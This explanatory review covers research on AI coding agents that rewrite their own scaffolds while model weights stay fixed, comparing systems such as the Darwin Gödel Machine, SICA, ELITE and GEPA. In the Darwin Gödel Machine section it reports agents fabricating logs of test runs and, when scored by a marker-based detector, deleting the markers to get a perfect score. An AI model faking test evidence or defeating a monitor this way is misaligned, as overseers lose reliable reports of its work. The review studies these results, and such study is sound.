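# Whether AI Agents Can Keep Improving by Rewriting Their Scaffolds While the Model Stays Fixed

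## What can be improved while a model's weights stay fixed

A language model is a program that continues text, guided by its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it run commands, open files, keep notes, and try again after an error. Engineers call this software the scaffold, or harness. It consists of code and written instructions, and language models can now write both, so an agent can rewrite its own scaffold. Several research groups have let agents do this for many rounds without changing the weights. Scores on test problems often rise fast and then level off. Researchers disagree about what stops the rise, and about whether each rewrite could ever help the agent make the next one enough for improvement to keep speeding up.

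### A coding agent and its two parts

A function named kernS in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, once crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the bug report as a good test for a coding agent. The agent gets the report and a copy of the SymPy code and has to repair the function.

A model alone cannot search code or edit files, since it only turns text into more text. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research group's account of how it runs bug-fixing tests, describes a very simple scaffold that lets the model do both. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, instructions that include not modifying the tests, and a list of tools: a command line, a text editor and a program that applies edits to files. The model replies with some reasoning and a request, such as to search the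 code for "kernS". The scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. Further turns open the file and change the faulty lines. After every turn, the scaffold tells the model how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) it has left, and if they run out, the scaffold submits the code as it stands.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, write such a system as a pair,

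$$S = (W, C),$$

where $W$ stands for the weights and $C$ for the scaffold. A survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, uses other letters for the same split and divides the scaffold further, into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. For the agent repairing kernS, the order to leave the tests alone belongs to the prompts. The command line is a tool, and the rule that ends the work when the tokens run out is control logic. Epoch's simple loop needs no memory across tasks, but a file of lessons from earlier repairs would count as one.

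The survey excludes the transient state from the pair. This state, which includes the conversation so far and any half-finished plan, affects the agent's next action as much as $W$ and $C$ do, but it disappears when the task ends. If an agent works out halfway through a repair how SymPy organizes its files, that knowledge helps with that repair, but it changes the scaffold only if the agent saves it where later tasks can find it.

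Published results for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of bug reports, show how much $C$ can matter when $W$ is the same. OpenAI pointed to these results in 2024. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems with an early scaffold that fetched relevant text and handed it to the model, and 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. The tenfold gap shows how much room there was for improvement through scaffolding, at least for a model of that period. But people designed those scaffolds, so the gap isn't evidence that an agent could find such improvements by itself. Epoch AI's scores also rose significantly after an upgrade in February 2026, but that upgrade changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits at once, so the result doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

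Anthropic uses "harness" and "scaffold" for the same thing, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes between them. Anthropic adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together.

### The improvement loop

Suppose the coding agent has attempted fifty bug reports and solved twenty. An improver, the agent or procedure that proposes changes to the scaffold, reads the logs of the thirty failures and finds that in many of them the agent submitted its edit without running the edited code. The improver writes a small tool that runs the relevant tests after every edit and adds it to the scaffold. The changed agent then attempts the bug reports again. If it solves more of them, the improver replaces the old scaffold with the new one; otherwise it discards the change and goes back to the logs.

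Most systems that rewrite scaffolds follow some version of this cycle: run tasks, read the logs, propose a change, test it, keep or discard it. With $C'$ for the proposed scaffold and $s$ for the score on the test tasks, the plainest rule for the last step is

$$C_{t+1} = \begin{cases} C' & \text{if } s(W, C') > s(W, C_t) \\ C_t & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and $W$ is the same on both sides. Ren and colleagues allow for more: in their formula an update may draw on every earlier scaffold, so an improver can return to an old version and branch off from there.

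The improver can be a separate program that never changes, or the agent being improved. In the second case, a better editing tool helps the agent both fix bugs in SymPy and edit its own code next time. This overlap is the main reason people hope the gains might compound.

The test step needs tasks that a computer can grade, and researchers often use three collections of them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug reports like the one about kernS. OpenAI selected them from the 2,294 in the original *SWE-bench* (2023) with the help of 93 software developers. The agent never sees the tests, and a repair counts only if the tests for the bug now pass and the tests for the rest of the code still do. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, Polyglot consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in six programming languages, and its standard version gives the model a second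 attempt after showing it the test results from the first. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks for an agent at a command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each comes with an instruction, an isolated environment, a test suite and a worked solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Its leaderboard lists scores for combinations of model and agent because, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, the agent can make a real difference to the result.

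An improver that sees the same tasks in every round can overfit the scaffold to them. The usual precaution is to hold some tasks out of the loop. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 tasks for the improvement process and 53 for the final test, balanced by difficulty. The starting agent solved 21 of the 36. With so few tasks, solving one more raises the score by 2.8 percentage points, so a lucky run can make a useless change look useful.

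### More computation, a new scaffold, new weights

Two other ways to make the coding agent solve more bug reports are easy to confuse with scaffold rewriting. One is to let it attempt each report ten times and submit the best attempt, using a selection procedure it already has. This uses more computation but changes neither $W$ nor $C$. The other is to train the model on the agent's successful repairs, which changes $W$. Scaffold rewriting changes $C$ and leaves $W$ fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script for running a test in isolation and reuses it in later rounds. The script lets the agent check repairs that it could not check before.

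They compare this to a craftsman whose hands stay the same while the workshop changes. Sharper tools let the hands do more without making them more dexterous. Extra computation searches among the results that a given pair $(W, C)$ can already reach, while training can raise the limit itself. They hypothesize that rewriting the scaffold widens the range of reachable results, up to some final limit imposed by the weights. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it.

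A single change often does two of these things. If the improver adds the rule "write five repairs and submit the one that passes the most tests", it rewrites the scaffold and also makes the agent use about five times as much computation per task. A higher score might then come from the extra attempts alone. To tell whether the rewriting itself helped, one has to compare the new and old agents using the same amount of computation, for example by giving the old agent five attempts too.

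The distinction between weights and scaffold also matters for oversight. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the weights as slow, costly and affecting all of a model's behavior, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to undo. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks schedule new assessments largely around training. An agent that rewrites its scaffold between two assessments may gain abilities without triggering a new one, and checking whether the weights have changed would not reveal the rewrite.

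### What "plateau" can mean

When a curve of scores flattens, people say that the agent has hit a plateau, and they can mean quite different things by it. They may mean that each round adds less than the round before. They may mean that performance has stopped below some ceiling, the highest level reachable under the given conditions. Or they may only mean that progress is failing to accelerate, which is compatible with the agent getting better in every single round. Three invented agents, each with a score in percent, show how far these come apart:

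| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 42 | 14 |
| 2 | 40 | 58 | 22 |
| 3 | 55 | 66 | 38 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Agent A gains 15 points in every round, so it keeps improving but never accelerates. Agent B's gains halve each time, from 32 points to 16, 8 and 4. If the halving continued forever, B's score would keep rising but never pass 74. Agent C's gains double each time, so only C accelerates. Someone who saw only the first and last scores could not tell the three apart.

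A run shows only that a model's ceiling is at least as high as the best score the run reached, so 74 may not be the ceiling for B's model. Another improver working with the same weights might find a scaffold that scores 85. B's slowdown would then have come from how its improver searched for changes.

Real data have the same ambiguity. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had Claude Sonnet revise its own repairs to 55 bug reports over four rounds, with the scaffold fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But solved tasks cannot add further gains, and the remaining tasks are fewer and harder, which would lower the average even if no ceiling were near. The tests can also cause the flattening. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models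 or the tasks were responsible in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Reviewers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

Acceleration is hard to measure. No agent can accelerate for long on a scale that ends at 100%; if C's gains doubled once more, its score would be 134%. The choice of unit matters too. Agent A improves steadily per round, but if its successive rounds took eight, four, two and one hours, its improvement per hour would be accelerating. Anyone claiming acceleration therefore has to specify the measure, such as points per round, points per dollar or hours per improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between repeated optimization and recursive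 improvement, in which gains make the system better at producing further gains. It finds limited cases of systems that improve how they produce their own updates, but no demonstration of reliable acceleration.

### From proof to testing

The expectation of acceleration predates language models. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He gave no procedure for a machine to improve itself safely. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described one in theory. A Gödel machine starts with a program for solving problems, a second program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what is known of its environment, and the utility it should maximize.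 The proof searcher tests pairs of possible rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that making a rewrite now yields more expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not automatically accept the first small gain.

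The demand for proof also keeps the machine theoretical. Schmidhuber acknowledged that it must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. For an agent built on a language model, that rules out nearly every improvement of interest. Nobody can prove, for example, that a new testing tool will help the agent repair SymPy, because that depends on the task and on what the model learned in training. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible version as out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived. Current systems test changes instead of proving their value. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, scores each rewritten agent on coding tasks. This gives a weaker guarantee than proof, because a test covers only the tasks in it. Douglas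 Lenat's program EURISKO was already modifying and testing its own problem-solving rules in the early 1980s, but according to Ren and colleagues it depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules. Today's coding agents rely mostly on automatic tests to reject unproductive changes.

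## Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single, deliberately simple coding agent. The agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, a command line and a file editor. The editor can only show or overwrite a whole file, so the agent has to rewrite the entire file to change one line with it. Zhang and colleagues let this agent and its descendants rewrite their own code for 80 rounds while the model stayed fixed, and the share of bug reports solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. They also reran the search with parts removed and tried the winning scaffold with other models, which makes the run unusually informative about where such gains come from.

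### One round of the search

The system keeps every working agent it has produced in an archive, and each round begins by drawing a parent from it. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its test tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, its chance of becoming the parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

The first factor favors agents with high scores, and the second favors agents that the search has not tried much. An agent with no children that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be drawn.

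Next, a second model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the failed repair, and the hidden tests with their results. It then proposes one improvement, written as a bug report about the agent's own software. Its instructions rule out proposals that would help with only one project. The parent works on this report as it would on any other, except that it edits a copy of its own code. The agent therefore makes the change itself, but the idea comes from an outside model that never changes. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, an edit could in principle include answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits and found no sign of that.

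The child is then tested in stages, because running 60 tasks with Claude costs about $350. The first ten tasks check whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the archive's top two gets another 140, for 200 in total. All 200 come from three Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy), so the test is narrower than the full benchmark.

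A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. This condition is looser than keeping a change only when the score rises, and 41 of the 80 children met it. The rules for selecting parents and admitting children stay fixed throughout. A later extension, *Hyperagents* (2026), also lets agents edit the procedure that generates the edits.

Tests can also mislead the search. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a project the company took part in, where agents wrote logs of test runs that had never happened and later took the logs as proof that their code worked. The researchers then had the system try to reduce this behavior, scoring it with a detector that relied on special markers in the logs. Some agents removed the markers and got a perfect score.

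### The run and its ablations

The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A second run, on Polyglot, used o3-mini to solve the exercises and Claude to make the edits. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The full-set result is the better measure because the search picked its winner using those 50 exercises.

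Progress on SWE-bench was uneven. Many later improvements built on agent 24. Performance fell twice in the final winner's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, when a new agent did worse than its parent. Both times, a later descendant beat all its predecessors, so the last gain came in the final 24 iterations. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

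In one ablation, the original weak agent made every edit, and its improved descendants only solved tasks. The score rose early, but the gains soon tapered off and the run ended at 39.0%. That was a gain of 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two thirds of the full gain did not require the agent making the edits to improve. The other 11 points could have come from producing more working agents rather than from better ideas for edits. Only 32.5% of the agents produced in the ablation could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full run, which gave the full run more chances to find a good one.

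In another ablation, the system had no archive and always edited its latest working version. It reached only 23.0%, because each bad edit became the starting point for the next one. When the researchers kept the archive but always chose its best agent as the parent, the system reached 39.7%. Choosing parents more widely mattered about as much as letting the agent that makes the edits improve. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers repeated only the full Polyglot search, three times, and its results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

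### The same scaffold with other models

Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the first and the last scaffold of the SWE-bench run:

| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The three models look about equally good in the starting scaffold. With better tools, their results diverge, and the newest model scores well above the search's final result. A stronger model could therefore get more out of the same scaffold than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did at the end of the run.

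In the Polyglot run, the scaffold evolved with o3-mini barely helped the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher in the starting scaffold (32.0%) than o3-mini did in the evolved one (30.7%), so changing the model helped as much as the whole search did.

Zhang and colleagues write that the system is "inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying FM" (foundation model). They suggest that a later version could also update the model by rewriting its own training script.

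### Six repairs

The code of the best SWE-bench agent differs from that of the first by six edits:

1. The agent checks its repair before submitting it, and tries again if the repair is empty or changes only test files.
2. The editor can show a chosen range of lines.
3. The editor can replace one piece of text without rewriting the whole file.
4. When the conversation gets too long for the model, the agent summarizes the older part and carries on.
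5. The agent writes up to three repairs, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model judge which is best.
6. Later attempts see the earlier ones and their test results, and the judge decides only ties.

The first four changes repair defects that most programmers would notice after a day with the starting agent. The last two also use extra computation. None of the paper's baselines gives the starting agent three attempts and the same judge, so there is no way to tell how many of the 30 points came from the extra attempts.

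OpenHands, a coding agent built by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model, so the search only about matched what human engineers had already achieved. Perhaps no scaffold could have raised this model's score above about 50%. Or the search may have rediscovered the standard features of coding agents, and neither it nor the programmers had yet found better ones.

### How many repairs a weak agent leaves

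If the second explanation is right, the gains should come mostly from a short list of missing parts. A system from around the same time, called SICA, fits this fairly well. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes it as a simpler loop, also run mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the best agent so far, judged by score, cost and speed, edits its own code. SICA too began with an editor that could only overwrite files, and it soon wrote itself better ones. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a name is defined in the code. Its score on 50 bug reports rose from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. But it set a new record in only four rounds (3, 4, 9 and 14) and often got worse in between, dropping to 27% in round 13.

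A second SICA experiment, on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), produced very little improvement. In many runs the agent passed questions on to o3-mini, which scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA without any scaffold. The starting agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the components the agent added to aid reasoning interrupted the model's own reasoning. A scaffold can give a model an editor it lacks, but these questions don't require one, and the model had already learned to reason in training.

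The most direct evidence comes from ELITE, a system that never tests its agents on tasks during the search (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*). In each round, the model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, and the agent implements each one in a separate copy of the code. The model then compares the seven versions and combines the compatible parts into one new agent. ELITE accepts the new agent based only on mechanical checks, such as whether the program starts and calls its tools correctly. Without these checks, three runs averaged 59.4%, slightly below the starting score.

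With the checks, ELITE raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of bug reports. The researchers also tested the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a variant that rates an agent by how well its descendants do, using the same model and starting scaffold. They reached 86.7% and 88.3%, respectively, one to three points above ELITE, after about 800 task runs each. The model could apparently find most of the useful repairs just by reading the code, which is plausible if the flaws are common and were described many times in its training text.

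In the run that Ren and colleagues followed most closely, the first accepted update took the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four together added only 5.0 points, and two of them lowered the score. *Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search* also reports an early gain, with GPT-5 mini improving by more than 11% in fewer than three steps.

The gains from testing were mostly on the tasks used in the search. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 63.3% and 62.7%, slightly below the starting agent's 64.0% on both. ELITE's agents scored 73.3% and 69.3%. In the original 2025 experiments, by contrast, the agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%. The results probably differ because o3-mini, which ran the agents on Polyglot in 2025, was held back by a bad editor, so any repair to it helped everywhere.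 The newer model already solved 64% with similar tools, which left fewer general repairs to find.

The improvements so far look like a finite list. If so, a better starting scaffold should leave less to gain, but the results are mixed. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line. The agent adds tools while working on a task rather than in separate rounds. After every step, a short reminder prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help and, if so, to write one. One such tool displayed a library-catalog format that the agent could not otherwise read. Writing tools this way added 3.2 to 4.8 points across four models. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists an intermediate case, HarnessFix, which repairs scaffolds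 using logs and went from 45.3% to 57.3%.

ELITE did better than that from the same kind of start. On mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3% over several updates. The score was 73.3% after the first accepted update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. Scores also rose by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 points on Polyglot. A strong model can thus still find useful changes to a widely used scaffold that people have developed, although mini-SWE-agent deliberately leaves out much of what larger scaffolds contain.

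### Learning from other agents' attempts

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a good tool found in one branch of the family tree stays there unless another branch happens to invent it again. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) removes this barrier by drawing two parents at a time, pooling their edits, logs and test results, and letting each produce a child from the shared material. Its best agent combined eight of the nine most useful tools found during the search. The best agent from the paper's version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced the same number of agents, had five.

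Weng and colleagues' main result is a rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified in 30 rounds, but the model changed during the run. To save money, they used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 20 rounds and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last ten. They note that the score rose especially fast in the middle and late stages, and suggest that the archive had by then collected enough ideas to combine. The change of model could explain the faster rise just as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same change of models and reached 56.7%, so pooling ideas probably helped, but it is unknown how much of the 51-point rise came from the scaffold.

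Xia and colleagues report that the 100-line mini-SWE-agent scored 70.6% with the same Claude model. The group-evolved agent had added 9,663 lines of code to reach nearly the same score, 71.0%. As with OpenHands, the search had matched a scaffold that people had written. This match was not a ceiling, though, because Live-SWE-agent scored 75.4% with the same model. The earlier match at 50% may not have been a ceiling either.

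*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence used for each edit. Most systems show the improver one failed attempt at one task. This system can also show it the same agent's attempts at two tasks, to separate a recurring weakness from an accident, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If one agent succeeded, the other can copy what the successful agent did differently. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The finished scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The system also reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

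This is the strongest evidence here that a small model can have a lot of capability that its scaffold doesn't use. A gain of more than 40 points with unchanged weights is hard to reconcile with the idea that scaffolds soon hit a limit set by the model, at least on short programming exercises, where an agent can run its code and try again.

### Which runs were still climbing

The table lists the main runs. The scores come from different tests and models, so they can be compared only within a row. Dashes mark missing values.

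| System | Model | Test | Start | End | Rounds | Last gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80 | after round 56 |
| SICA, Robeyns and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 17% | 53% | 15 | round 14 |
| Live-SWE-agent, Xia and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 70.6% | 75.4% | none | does not apply |
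| Group-Evolving Agents, Weng and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 71.0% | 30 | – |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% | – | – |
| ELITE, Ren and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% (mean of three runs) | 10 | round 9 at the latest, in one run |
| ELITE on mini-SWE-agent, Ren and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 71.7% | 83.3% | 10 | after the third of six accepted updates |

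SICA set its last record one round before the end, and the Darwin Gödel Machine set its own in the last third of the run. ELITE on mini-SWE-agent was also still gaining in its later updates. With DeepSeek, ELITE had slowed down sharply after its first success. Weng and colleagues list the gain from each edit in their best agent, and these show a similar slowdown: the first four brought 10, 10, 22 and 10 points, and the last three 1, 5 and 2. (They add up to more than the total rise, so they are only a rough guide.)

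A new best score late in a run is weak evidence that the agent was still improving. SICA's last one beat its previous best by about three bug reports, a margin small enough to be luck. The early flattening of scores is also weak evidence that the agents had reached a limit, because SICA, ELITE and the Darwin Gödel Machine all stopped after a set number of rounds, and none had gone a long stretch without progress before then.

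## Automatic editing of prompts, workflows and tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA have an agent edit its own code. In many other systems, an improver edits the scaffold and a separate solver uses it to do the tasks. This separation lets a strong, expensive model improve the scaffold of a cheap one, and researchers can compare improvers by giving them all the same solver. The systems differ in how much the improver may change, from a few lines of instructions to the whole program.

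### Rewriting the instructions

GEPA changes only prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested it on six sets of tasks, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. For these questions, the solver searches with the question, summarizes what it finds, and writes a second search query for whatever is still missing. The starting prompt for the second query was a one-line instruction to write a query from the question and the summary.

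In each round, GEPA picks one version of the prompts and runs the solver on a few training tasks. It records the solver's reasoning and tool calls, the score, and any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads these records, writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, and rewrites one of the prompts. If the solver now does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds the new version to a pool and scores it on a separate validation set. On HotpotQA, GEPA expanded the one-line prompt into a page of advice. For example, when the question asks about a region but the first search found the population of a small parish within it, the new prompt instructs the solver to name the region in the second query.

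The rule for choosing which version to revise next matters a great deal, because always continuing from the one with the best average may neglect versions that solve tasks it fails. GEPA therefore finds the top scorers on each validation task. It drops any version that another one matches or beats on every task, then draws at random from the rest (the Pareto set) in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is a top scorer. On average, a version that leads on ten tasks is chosen a third as often as one that leads on thirty.

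On four of the collections, this rule raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, by 12.4 points. Always continuing from the best version raised it by 6.1. In the example of this second rule that Agrawal and colleagues plot, the first edit helped, but the search spent the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it. The search method caused this plateau, since the same model improved more on the same budget under the first rule.

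They also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs per collection and raised Qwen3 8B's average score across the six collections from 45.2 to 48.9. GEPA raised it to 54.9 with between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per collection. GEPA's biggest lead was on HotpotQA, where it scored 62.3 and reinforcement learning scored 43.3. But reinforcement learning did better on AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, scoring 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0. Written advice may help less where a model mainly needs more skill at long calculations; SICA also gained little on competition mathematics. The comparison covers only one training method and a model with eight billion weights, so it doesn't show that editing prompts beats training in general.

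The prompts also worked for another model. Those evolved with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the advice apparently concerned the tasks rather than Qwen's quirks.

### From prompts to whole programs

A better prompt cannot give the solver a tool it lacks. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), by Hu, Lu and Clune, widened the search from prompts to code. *Meta-Harness*, by Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), describes ADAS as a method in which a "meta-agent" programs new agents, building on its earlier discoveries. The *Meta-Harness* system gives the improver more freedom and much more to read. The scaffold is a Python file, and the improver, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, may rewrite any of it, including the prompts, memory and control logic. The improver also chooses which files to read from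 a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round.

The improver found a much better scaffold when it could read the full logs. In an experiment on sorting texts into categories, an improver that saw only code and scores found a scaffold with 41.3% accuracy. Adding summaries of the logs gave a best result of 38.7%, while adding the full logs gave 56.7%. These scores come from the tasks used in the search. On test examples from the same three datasets, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed one. Its lead shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9 on nine datasets not used in the search. On one of the original three, where the task is to identify the chemicals a given molecule was made from, no scaffold scored above 16%. The solver probably lacked the necessary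 knowledge of chemistry, which a scaffold of this kind can't easily supply.

Lee and colleagues also started a search from two scaffolds that people had already tuned for Terminal-Bench 2.0. With Opus 4.6, the better of the two solved 74.7% of the tasks, and the search raised this to 76.4%, a gain of one or two tasks out of the same 89 that the search had used. A human-built scaffold on the public leaderboard scored 81.8% with the same model, although Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that result from the published code. If that result is right, the model can score about five points higher than it did with the scaffold the search found.

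Results differ on which part of a scaffold is most worth editing. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes its gains on Terminal-Bench to tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), rather than to the system prompt. GEPA's gains came entirely from prompts, but it did not edit tools, and it started from prompts as short as one line. Both results are therefore consistent with editing helping most where the starting scaffold is weakest.

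### Nine improvers and one solver

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same scaffold to improve. The model using the scaffold to solve tasks was always DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started with only a command line and a way to submit its answer. Each improver could test its changes on 160 tasks, for up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. The researchers then scored each final scaffold on 448 other tasks from the same five collections. These collections cover web research and hard factual questions ("search"), professional documents and spreadsheets ("office"), and a mix of everyday agent tasks ("general"). Search and office each count for 40% of the overall score.

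| Improver | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
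| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| People (a specialist scaffold for each area) | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained overall. The starting agent had no search tool, so GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools for searching the web and fetching pages, and a program that strips scripts and styling from the pages but keeps the links. Every improver gained at least 12 points in search, while none gained more than 3.3 in office work. Huang and colleagues suggest that office tasks need specialized procedures that are hard to discover. Office tasks also left less room for improvement, since the starting scaffold was only 5.5 points behind the human-built one.

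Two improvers beat the human-built scaffold on general tasks, but by only two tasks out of 64. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment once, and repeated tests of identical code differed by up to 2.2 points, so small gaps in the table mean little. They also selected tasks on which better scaffolds had tended to score higher in a trial, so gains on an ordinary mix of tasks would probably be smaller. The broad ranking is more believable because *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) also found that newer models are generally better at improving scaffolds.

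Several runs stopped improving early. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached its best validation score, 46.5, in round 3. The next seven rounds scored between 35.9 and 43.0, and it submitted a version that had scored 42.6. Qwen3.6-27B rose from 33.0 to 49.7 by round 10, then added a faulty checking step that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. It repaired the fault but submitted a version that had scored 45.4 instead of returning to its best one. A simple rule that restores the best scaffold would have given both runs a higher final score.

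Kimi K2.7 Code did restore its best version, which scored 45.9 in round 13, after seven further changes failed to help. The solver had not reached its limit, although this plateau looks more like a real ceiling. Claude Opus 4.8's best-so-far score on the same validation tasks averaged 51.4 over its whole run. Kimi spent its last rounds on small variations of prompts and limits and didn't try a different design.

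Huang and colleagues also ran GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max with limits of 10, 15 and 20 rounds, raising the time and step limits in proportion. The final score on the 448 tasks rose with each increase for both models. They ran each setting only once, so chance may have played a part, but the results don't suggest that improvement had stopped for good after ten rounds.

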